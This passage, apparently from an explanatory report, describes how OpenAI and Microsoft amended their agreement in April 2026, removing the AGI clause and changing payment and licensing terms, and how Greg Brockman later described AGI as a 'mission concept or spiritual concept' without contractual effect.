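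The panel apparently never had to rule. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, and the announcement from OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now obtain one too. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce it if it reaches AGI.

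129 days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to ask what he meant.
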